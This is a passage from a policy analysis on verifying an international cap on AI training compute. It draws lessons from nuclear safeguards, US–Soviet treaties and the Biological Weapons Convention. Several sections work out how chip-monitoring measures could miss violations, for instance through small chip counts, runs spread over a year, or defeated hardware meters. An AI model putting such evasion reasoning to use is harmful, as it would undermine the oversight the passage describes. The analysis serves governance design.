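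| The same, in pure compounds or fresh fuel | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state could finish the bomb parts before the Agency was due to notice. The quantities are also open to dispute. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the Agency's figure. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that adopting the lower number would require about twice as many inspections, which the Agency cannot afford. The Agency's figure therefore reflects its budget as well as physics.

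### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared a small stock of reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year and always found the fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors had no practical right to look there, because their job was to check what Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspection teams much wider powers, and they uncovered a weapons programme that had employed thousands of people.

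Iraq had also planned to break the rules using its declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to extract the fuel's highly enriched uranium and build one bomb before anyone could react, but the war ended the effort.

The Agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state accepts on top of its basic agreement. The state must report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice and take swabs for traces of nuclear material, to check whether the state's declaration is complete as well as correct. In 2025 the IAEA reported that 47 states had still not brought the protocol into force.

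A few swabs had already cast doubt on North Korea's account of its plutonium production. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single trial two years earlier. Some of the plutonium in a sample decays into americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can tell when the plutonium was last purified. Samples from the plant at Yongbyon pointed to at least three separations between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that supposedly came from it. American satellite pictures also showed what looked like two undeclared waste stores.

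The International Atomic Energy Agency caught a false declaration by North Korea within months of its first inspection there. When the agency asked to see two waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Good inspectors can warn other governments, but those governments still have to act on the warning.

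Inspectors also lose a great deal when their access stops. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. The next month, the IAEA reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium, according to an agency report (IAEA, 2025). In November, the IAEA's director general was still asking for access to the bombed sites and the uranium.

### What Washington and Moscow accepted

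Neither the United States nor China has ever been under full IAEA safeguards. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the Agency's findings for the five recognised nuclear powers cover only "selected facilities". The American and Russian missile treaties are therefore a closer precedent for a cap led by two nuclear powers. Under those treaties, each side sent its own inspectors instead of relying on an international inspectorate.

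START, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads. Both treaties combined four methods.

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year on the number, type and location of their weapons. Every missile and bomber also had its own identification number.

Under New START, the United States and Russia notified each other of changes to their nuclear forces. For example, each government had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. The two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023.

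During START's fifteen years in force, American teams made more than 600 inspections of bases in Russia and other former Soviet states, and teams from those countries made more than 400 in the United States. New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year. They had made 328 in total, almost exactly their full quota for nine years, when the pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020. Inspections never resumed, and the treaty has since expired.

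They also promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as satellites, or to hide things from them. After the United States cut up B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert, it left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that Russian satellites could count them. START also required each side to share nearly all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the information needed to interpret it.

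These methods protected secrets fairly well. A New START inspector chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose and showed the covered warheads. The inspector could count them without learning their design.

The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles took a similar approach to factories. For thirteen years American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. They could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the plants.

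### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, but it may cover equipment, switch off computers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter. The inspectors should get inside about five days after the first notice. No government has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in April 1997.

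Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the team finds nothing, the accused government can claim that inspectors have cleared it, and it may demand an inspection in return. Supporters of the system think the possibility of an inspection is enough to deter cheating. They may be right, but inspections can't show whether they are, because none has ever taken place.

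A great advantage of New START was that each side had a quota of inspections and used it without having to accuse the other of a violation. The MIRI draft instead follows the CWC, allowing up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, each based on credible information about a violation. Inspectors would enter within 24 hours of the council's decision, faster than under the CWC, and could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. But both Washington and Beijing would have to approve each inspection, so the faster timetable may make no difference. A yearly quota of short-notice inspections that didn't require an accusation or a vote would probably be used far more.

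### From warheads to chips

The MIRI draft has a counterpart for nearly every step described so far.

| Arms-control practice | Counterpart for AI chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring nuclear plants and missile bases | Declaring every data centre with more than 16 H100-equivalents | An honest-looking list may be incomplete |
| Material accounts and missile numbers | A register of each chip's type, location, serial number and connections | There are vastly more chips than missiles |
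| Notice of missile movements | 14 days' notice of any chip transfer, which inspectors may watch | Companies move and replace chips all the time |
| Watching the gates of missile plants | Tracking chips from manufacture to installation | A chip's abilities do not show from outside |
| Seals, cameras and sampling | Cameras, power and network measurements, and checks on the computation | Most of the technology is unfinished |
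| The Additional Protocol and challenge inspections | Challenge inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence | Inspectors need to know where to look |

The first three rows look manageable for large sites. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip stays on the register until inspectors certify its destruction, much as the IAEA tracks nuclear waste until nobody can practicably recover the material. Parties would also have to keep the number of sites small enough to monitor, and inspectors might, for example, have the right to reach any site within 12 hours of an international airport.

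AI chip production is harder to monitor than missile production was at Votkinsk, where a forbidden missile was too big to leave in a small truck. Inspectors would have to work inside the supply chain, starting with the factories that make processors and the special high-speed memory that AI chips need, which helps distinguish them from phone chips. Scher and colleagues think monitoring is quite feasible because so few companies make the key parts. The draft would stop production where monitoring isn't feasible.

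Checking how chips are used is the hardest part. A data centre may lawfully run a chatbot on the same chips that could train a forbidden model. The draft would keep inspectors on site continuously, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. But while a nuclear inspector can look at a dial or a fuel rod, nobody can see what a chip is computing by looking at it. The operator would therefore declare each job, and inspectors would compare the declaration with measurements of power, heat and network traffic, or rerun part of the job to see whether they got the same result.

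### A significant quantity of computation

The IAEA's method starts from the amount of material that matters. For a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, the equivalent is the number of chips that could complete a forbidden run before inspectors noticed. Suppose inspectors want to detect a violation within 30 days, close to the Agency's goal for bomb-grade material. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at its 16-bit peak, and perhaps half that in a well-run job:

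chips = 10²⁴ ÷ (2.6 million seconds × 4.95 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) ≈ 780

So 780 H100s could reach the limit in a month. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, 390 would be enough. The MIRI draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, which 78 chips could reach in a month at the 16-bit rate.

Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could find a site with 1,000 chips, let alone 100. Detection therefore becomes doubtful at a significant quantity for the main cap, and is poor at a significant quantity for further training. This is a strong argument for tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, also recommends this, partly because many small sites may one day be able to work as one.

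Declared sites have their own version of the Rokkasho problem. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 780 chips are less than 0.8 percent of the total. Inspectors could find every chip in its rack and still miss a violation if they could not explain 0.8 percent of the month's computing. The whole site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours. Monthly visits would not catch a run that short, so large sites need continuous monitoring or a physical limit on what their chips can do.

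Verification is much easier if the cap is set well below the level of compute that would be dangerous. Paul Nitze, an American arms-control negotiator, argued in the 1980s that verification was good enough if it caught a militarily significant violation in time to respond. START could tolerate a little uncertainty because a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between arsenals of thousands. Similarly, if a model became dangerous only at 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure used earlier for illustration, inspectors could miss a run slightly above a much lower cap without disaster. They would need to catch a run that used 78,000 H100s for a month, which would be very hard to hide.

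But better algorithms would shrink that number. If training became three times as efficient each year, 78,000 would fall to 780 in a little over four years. The eight-kilogram figure for plutonium does not fall in this way. Unless limits on research slowed the decline, an AI inspectorate would have to keep improving to remain as effective as it was at the start.

### What is ready now

The main studies agree that inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that teams could visit data centres, record the chips and install cameras without any new technology. They judged that most other methods would need years of research, though giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology.

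Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and described six largely separate layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three depend on people and need relatively little preparation. It is unclear how well they would work, since loyal or frightened workers may say nothing. The first three need hardware, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems. Their study also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A training run at the MIRI limit could be much smaller, so their cautious optimism does not fully apply to that draft.

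Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion under harsher assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume that scattered data centres can train a model together with little loss, that algorithms improve fast, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work. Under these assumptions, they judge that rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs special monitoring hardware in each data centre, plus a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. Computers there could check sensitive jobs without showing either government the other's secrets.

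*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the most detailed assessment of the hardware, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Among methods of verifying a party's claims, Ansari considers only physical inspection deployable now. Power measurements can already reveal a large computing site, but on their own they cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling. Software has identified training jobs with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to deceive it. Even 95 percent accuracy could be far too low at a site where only 0.8 percent of the computing matters.

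Some useful tools are close to ready. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering coded messages from servers at known locations, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Chip registries also need engineering more than new science.

Reliable meters inside the chips are further away. NVIDIA's H100 already counts its operations, but the company built those counters for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, and puts the total for the most important mechanisms at six to eight years or more. By then chipmaking may have spread to more countries (by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic estimate), which would make it harder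 to require the meters everywhere. These dates are rough because they rely on one researcher's reading of published work.

Devices added to existing chips might come sooner. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one type, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, in less than two years. They also liked the cruder idea of restricting the connections between groups of chips. Running a finished chatbot requires far less data to pass between groups than training a new model does, so slow connections would hamper training while still allowing chatbots to run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

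These devices have to reveal tampering, but they don't have to prevent it. An IAEA seal, for example, shows whether someone has opened a container. Ansari argues for the same standard for chips. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so to thousands without leaving evidence would be much harder.

A cap signed next year would at first have to rely on people, cameras and the crudest technical limits. Where those could not give enough assurance, the MIRI draft would require the chips to be switched off, which inspectors can easily confirm. The cap would therefore be verifiable from the start, but a large part of the world's AI hardware might have to sit idle for years. Governments would be far more likely to accept the agreement if better verification tools already existed.

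### Where the comparison breaks down

Many researchers think nuclear weapons are a misleading model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that model and collects the main objections. AI has uses across the economy, unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow military technology. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes quickly. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the power of the atomic bomb was clear after Hiroshima.

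The commercial differences between plutonium and AI chips matter most for verification. Plutonium has few buyers, and an unexplained kilogram is alarming anywhere. AI chips are ordinary business equipment that companies buy in huge numbers, resell, and throw away after a few years. They aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders can't detect them. Inspectors would have to spend time on unexplained chips, even though most cases would turn out to be clerical errors.

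A computation also leaves no physical trace like the plutonium that exposed North Korea. Plutonium retains evidence of its history for decades, and a state can't easily remove it from a building. Once a training run ends, the chips look the same as before. The remaining evidence is in records, people's memories and the model itself, and the violator controls most of it. Inspectors therefore need to collect evidence while the chips are running, because they may learn nothing if they arrive a year late.

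Lateness also matters because a finished model is a file that people can copy as often as they like, whereas a stolen kilogram of plutonium is in one place and can make only so many bombs. Ansari notes that the largest models take up terabytes, which makes theft somewhat easier to notice, but this helps little when the owner is making the copies. The IAEA can sometimes put material back under seal after a violation, but an AI inspectorate could seldom be sure that it had found every copy of a model.

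Governments would object most strongly to exposing secrets. A company's code, data and models may be worth billions, and an army's may reveal its war plans. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between openness and security as the central political problem for some agreements. Under New START, hosts could cover a warhead because inspectors only needed to count it. With AI, inspectors would often need to check the code and data that the host wants to keep secret. The MIRI draft would use more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, which protects secrets but makes the process harder to trust.

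Mauricio Baker, who later led the 2025 study, took a more hopeful view in a 2023 essay on lessons from nuclear arms control. As Ansari quotes it, Baker argued that "with certain preparations" the foreseeable difficulties would shrink to levels that arms control had already "successfully managed". According to Hatz's summary, the preparations are to concentrate on things that inspectors can verify, such as chips, and to develop the technical methods and institutions in advance. On this view, inspectors would account for a limited number of expensive chips from a few factories, much as they did with missiles, rather than search for software in general.

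Baker's argument is persuasive for large stocks of chips. Serial numbers, notice of transfers, factory monitoring and regular visits would give the United States and China a good picture of each other's big data centres, which both could check using the satellites and spies they already have. The largest training runs need a lot of hardware, which critics overlook when they say that AI is just software.

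The argument is weaker for checking what the chips are doing, because most of the preparations it depends on have not happened. In April 2026, three years after Baker's essay, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet manufactured either of two leading designs for secure chip controls or tested them against physical attack. The IAEA had been carrying out inspections for about eight years when the NPT took effect in 1970, and it still failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

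## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The BWC has never had inspectors. Britain proposed a separate ban on germ weapons in 1968, and President Nixon gave up the American ones in November 1969. In 1971 the Soviet Union, which had long refused foreign inspections on its soil, agreed to a treaty without any. The United States accepted this because it had already decided that the weapons were of little use to it. The treaty took effect in March 1975 and now has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office. Governments that adopted a cap on AI training before anyone could properly check compliance would be relying on much the same arrangement.

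### A ban by purpose

Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The parties also give up weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Article I does not list banned agents or set quantity limits. It uses a general-purpose criterion, which forbids any agent or toxin unless the holder has a permitted purpose and the type and amount fit that purpose.

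Botulinum toxin, for example, is one of the most poisonous substances known and a treatment for muscle spasms and wrinkles. The world's doctors need only tiny amounts of it, so a government could easily justify holding a few milligrams but would struggle to justify a kilogram.

The convention's wording has aged well. The negotiators finished it before genetic engineering existed, but it covers engineered germs and even undiscovered pathogens, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out. Lewis's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that American researchers recently used AI to design viruses that attack *E. coli*. If they had designed a virus for a weapon, the 1972 text would have applied without amendment. A FLOP limit, by contrast, starts to go out of date as soon as algorithms improve.

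The drawback is that compliance depends on intent. Biology is dual-use, meaning that the same equipment serves peaceful and military ends, and Lewis recalls that early planners even considered restricting breweries. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a hidden weapons programme, and that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible.

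Three secret American projects that *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001 show how hard the judgement can be. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts and was planning to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials called all three defensive because they were meant to show what an enemy could do. Critics thought the bomblet broke the rule against equipment designed for hostile use. Inspecting the bomblet could not have settled the dispute, because both sides agreed on what it was.

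### What the parties have instead

The convention requires each government to prohibit biological weapons work on its own territory, but many were slow to pass the necessary laws. The United States did not make such work a federal crime for private individuals until 1990, fifteen years after it ratified the treaty.

Since 1987 the parties have also exchanged yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. No article of the treaty requires these reports, and nobody checks them. Fewer than half the parties filed one in any year until the early 2020s, and only somewhat more than half do now. The treaty's support unit in Geneva, which collects the declarations, has four staff members, including one the parties agreed to add in 2022, while the organisation that runs the CWC employs about 500.

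A party that suspects a violation can ask for consultations. Cuba did so in 1997, alleging that an American aircraft had dropped crop-eating insects, but the other parties could not reach a conclusion. A party can also complain to the UN Security Council, and the others have promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. However, any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or its allies.

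Russia made the first such complaint in 2022. It accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and a consultative meeting in September ended without agreement. Russia then asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it failed without a veto, but any of the three opponents could have vetoed it even if the complaint had been backed by good evidence.

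### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, along with Britain and the United States, kept the treaty's official documents. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug business and developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Including the military laboratories, the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and was much larger than any biological weapons programme the Soviet Union had run before the ban.

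On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The argument lasted more than a decade. Researchers who visited in 1992 and 1993 found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the release.

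Foreign governments learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up the sites and denied everything. The visitors knew from Pasechnik what to look for and left convinced that the work was offensive, but they could not prove it.

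Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and banned it by decree. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended in the mid-1990s because Russia would not open its military laboratories. The State Department still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

The ban also failed to reassure the Soviet Union, which was violating it. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly making germ weapons too. Under a training cap without inspections, a Chinese laboratory might similarly break the limit because it wrongly believed an American one already had.

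### The protocol of 2001

In January 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their defence work, vaccine plants and laboratories that handled the most dangerous agents. A small inspectorate would have made routine visits to some declared sites and investigated suspected violations anywhere. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes.

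The United States objected that inspections would not catch a cheat. A germ weapons programme needs little space and no rare material, and its staff can sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. Inspections that found nothing might then give other governments false comfort. The United States also objected that inspections would expose secrets about defences against germ attack and about drug companies' strains and production methods, and it feared that the protocol would weaken its export controls.

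Supporters, including the EU's members, replied that nobody expected certainty, but that visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive, since a fake vaccine plant would have to convince experts who could question its staff. The draft let hosts limit what visitors saw, and British officials had run practice inspections which suggested that companies could protect their secrets. Some supporters added that the United States was rejecting the visits for weaknesses its own negotiators had helped to introduce.

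Both sides could have cited the 1991 visits. As the Americans would have predicted, access had not produced proof, but it had turned one defector's story into a firm judgement by two governments. The American case was strong against calling the protocol full verification, but weaker as a reason to have no inspections at all, which is what the parties have had in the 25 years since.

Doubts about detection and fears for commercial secrets would come up in talks on a training cap too. The BWC's parties also accepted the ban first and left inspections for later, by which time those that disliked inspections already had the treaty they wanted. Miotti's draft treaty takes a similar risk by leaving its inspection rules to later talks. The MIRI draft includes them in the original agreement, which is probably the better choice even though it would make the agreement harder to negotiate.

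### Talks in Geneva and an American idea

In 2022 the parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. The group decides by consensus and was supposed to finish by the end of 2025. It missed that date, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that followed.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The talks are further from success than this figure suggests, because no paragraph binds anyone until everyone accepts the whole. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales of biological equipment, while importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes these transfer controls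 as deeply contested. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December. In a video message, Guterres told delegates that the treaty had helped prevent catastrophe for more than 50 years but still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even full agreement in Geneva would not change that soon, because the draft would create one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation, but would leave verification for a further working group to discuss.

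On 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel saw a valuable political opportunity after two decades of American reluctance, although no specialist expected AI alone to close the verification gap.

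Little has followed. On 15 December 2025 the State Department's top arms-control official, Thomas DiNanno, spoke at an event in Geneva. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion question. DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He raised verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a writer who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years. Washington had issued no working paper or fact sheet on the system by then, and CBW Events records no American proposal for such a system at the August session.

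AI might well help analysts notice an odd pattern of purchases or publications, but it would still have to infer what a laboratory's work was for. An accused government could dispute that inference as easily as Soviet officials disputed the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths.

### Does training resemble biology or nuclear work?

AI training resembles biology in three ways. The same methods produce harmless and dangerous models, many thousands of people know those methods, and companies guard the details. But AI training also resembles nuclear work, because it needs scarce equipment made in a few factories.

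At today's thresholds, AI training's resemblance to nuclear technology matters more than its resemblance to biology. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 780 H100s working for a month, and chips can't multiply as bacteria do, so an inspector can learn a lot by counting them. Counting vials of bacteria would reveal little, because a biologist can turn one vial into a tank within days. After training, the biological comparison becomes more relevant because a finished model is even easier to copy than a germ.

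It also shifts as the computation needed for a given ability falls. Suppose, as in earlier illustrations, that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, or 78,000 H100s running for a month. The table shows how long it would take for better algorithms to reduce the number of chips needed to what sites of various sizes could hold. Scher and colleagues made the judgements about detection.

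| H100s needed for a month | Could outsiders find the site? | If efficiency triples each year | If it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably, and easily | 1.9 years | 11 months |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 4 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult | 6.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 16 | The draft would not require its registration | 7.7 years | 3.7 years |

On these assumptions, biology becomes the better comparison after roughly four to six years at the slower rate of progress, or two to three at the faster one. A violator could bring that date forward by spreading the training run over a year instead of a month, which would need only a twelfth of the chips. At the slower rate, progress would take more than two years to reduce the number of chips needed by that much. Tracking chips from the factory or limiting research would delay the date.

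For the entries at the bottom of the table, AI could be even harder to control than biology. Germ weapons take practical skill as well as knowledge, whereas people can copy a working training program that they could never have written. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, nobody fell ill because it had used a harmless vaccine strain.

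The resemblance to nuclear arms control is therefore temporary, and a cap's drafters should provide for inspections early, while large runs still need thousands of chips and inspecting them is feasible. Early inspections could also establish routines, records and staff before the task gets harder. If governments waited until a dangerous run fitted into a small office, they would have to start inspecting an activity that was already easy to hide, the same problem the BWC's parties faced in 1972.

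### Does an unverified ban build a norm?

Supporters of the BWC have a serious case. Germ weapons did not spread the way many people had feared, and CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit. No government today claims a right to have them. The Soviet Union hid its programme at great expense, and when Yeltsin admitted it, he could recommit Russia to an existing promise. In its 2022 complaint, Russia also treated biological weapons work as a disgrace, whatever the merits of the accusation.

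But the treaty wasn't the only reason for restraint. Lewis argues that germ weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. Nuclear powers also had a more reliable way to threaten their enemies. Most armies did not much want germ weapons, so a ban was always likely to look successful. It is hard to say how much of the restraint came from the law, because the law and the lack of military interest came at the same time.

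The Soviet record strongly supports the opposite claim, that an unverified ban mainly binds the honest, because the Soviet Union expanded its program while the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. But the claim is too strong as a general rule. Because of the treaty, Soviet leaders had to disguise their work, so a defector could damage them by revealing it. National laws also bind private people, honest or not, wherever a government enforces them. This would matter for AI because companies do most of the largest training runs.

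A norm against large training runs would have much less to build on than the ban on biological weapons did. Germ warfare disgusted people long before 1972, and governments banned its use in 1925. Developers announce large models with pride, and customers pay for them. A secret stock of anthrax also has no use in peacetime, whereas a secret model could write software, plan operations or break into foreign networks every day. Heavy use might expose the model, because rivals would wonder where the new abilities came from, but an intelligence agency could gain much from careful use.

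Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that if the parties to a cap could not physically stop one another from training, reputation would be the great powers' main reason to comply. Finke adds that a good reputation is worth most to a state that still gains from trade, and that an AI leader might not need trade. On that reasoning, a norm would do least to restrain the party with the most to gain from breaking it.

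Even modest inspections would help, because they create duties that a party can visibly break. Baker and colleagues note that drafters could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The BWC has almost nothing of this kind. A government that files no declaration and admits no visitors has broken no specific rule, so other states can accuse it of a violation only if they can prove it has a weapons programme.

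An unverified cap on AI training would probably be better than no cap if governments used it as a short first step, mostly to restrain companies. It would be a poor basis for trust between the United States and China, because each would have reason to suspect the other. The country with the freer press and employees more willing to speak out would also be more likely to have its violations exposed.

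### Banning "superintelligence" alongside a number

A training agreement could combine both methods, with a FLOP limit that inspectors can check and a ban based on purpose for cases the limit doesn't cover. Miotti's draft outlines such a combination.

The CWC is a good precedent for combining a broad ban with specific rules. It bans all toxic chemicals meant for weapons, using the same general-purpose criterion as the BWC, and its schedules add specific rules for listed chemicals. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Novichoks were not on the schedules, but the broad ban already covered them, and the parties added them to the schedules the following year.

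A training agreement could use its compute threshold in the same way. Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of such thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be dangerous, and the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold already works like this. The ban itself would be defined by purpose and apply to training runs of every size, so a company that found a way to build superintelligence with 10²³ FLOP could not argue that it had obeyed the treaty.

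The BWC's own wording would not work, though, because a superintelligence, unlike a plague bomb, would have many peaceful justifications. Its developers could sincerely say that they meant to cure cancer. The agreement would have to forbid the ability itself, whatever the motive, and so would have to define it. Scholefield and colleagues quote a list of dangerous capabilities that includes deception, long-term planning, AI development and "self-proliferation". Drafters could attach such a list as evidence of what the ban covers, but, as with the "precursor" traits in the American bill, the parties would have to specify how much of each ability to allow.

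A treaty's drafters would also have to decide what a developer must know or intend to be in breach. A ban on intending to build superintelligence would not cover a company that builds it by accident, and a ban on building it would apply only after the training run had finished. A workable rule might forbid any run that a developer intends, or has good reason to expect, to produce the listed abilities. Inspectors could look for evidence in research plans, internal forecasts and the results of smaller runs. That evidence is better than anything a biological weapons inspector could get from a clean fermenter, although a government could keep a secret programme's plans out of the files.

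A purpose ban on AI training would also have trouble separating research from production. Article I of the BWC forbids parties to "develop" weapons but does not mention research, so scientists may study dangerous microbes for peaceful reasons. In AI, a single training run can be both research and production, so a purpose ban would restrict ordinary research sooner than the BWC does.

Each method would have its own political risk. A government can propose a numerical limit that suits itself. Lewis writes that in talks on conventional arms, China deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A ban on a vaguely defined purpose invites accusations that nobody can settle, like Russia's in 2022. Inspectors should therefore enforce the numerical limit, and a suspected breach of the purpose ban should lead first to compulsory consultations and access to the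 project's records. If the records showed that smaller training runs were becoming dangerous, the parties would have good reason to lower the limit.

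## Enforcement against violators and outsiders

Once inspectors or spies find a forbidden training run, other governments' lawful options for stopping it depend on whether the offending state joined the agreement. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. A non-party can accept a particular duty without joining, but only expressly and in writing. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without breaking the NPT because they had never joined it.

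A treaty rule can also come to bind outsiders as customary law if nearly all states follow it and believe the law requires them to. This usually takes years, and a state that objects from the start can stay exempt. The countries that refused to join a training cap would probably object.

The same distinction affects penalties. Any government may take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing visas. If a state breaches a duty it owes to another, the injured state may also suspend some of its own duties in return, for instance by freezing the other state's assets. Lawyers call this a countermeasure, and it can never include force. A non-party that trained a huge model would not have breached the cap, so the parties could not justify countermeasures on that ground. The table shows the probable legal position if the Security Council has not acted.

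| Measure | Against a party that breaks the cap | Against a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| Visa bans, ending aid | Lawful | Lawful |
| Refusing AI chips | Lawful if the agreement provides for it | Needs a defence under trade law |
| Freezing state assets | Probably lawful as a countermeasure | Hard to justify |
| Cyber sabotage without physical damage | Disputed | Harder to justify, since no breach came first |
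| Seizing or bombing hardware on its territory | Unlawful without its consent, unless in self-defence | Same |

### From a question to a penalty

Enforcement in the MIRI draft starts when one party notifies another that it suspects a violation. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the CWC. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadline will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before taking drastic action. They think it may need to be even shorter, which seems right because about 4,700 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five days.

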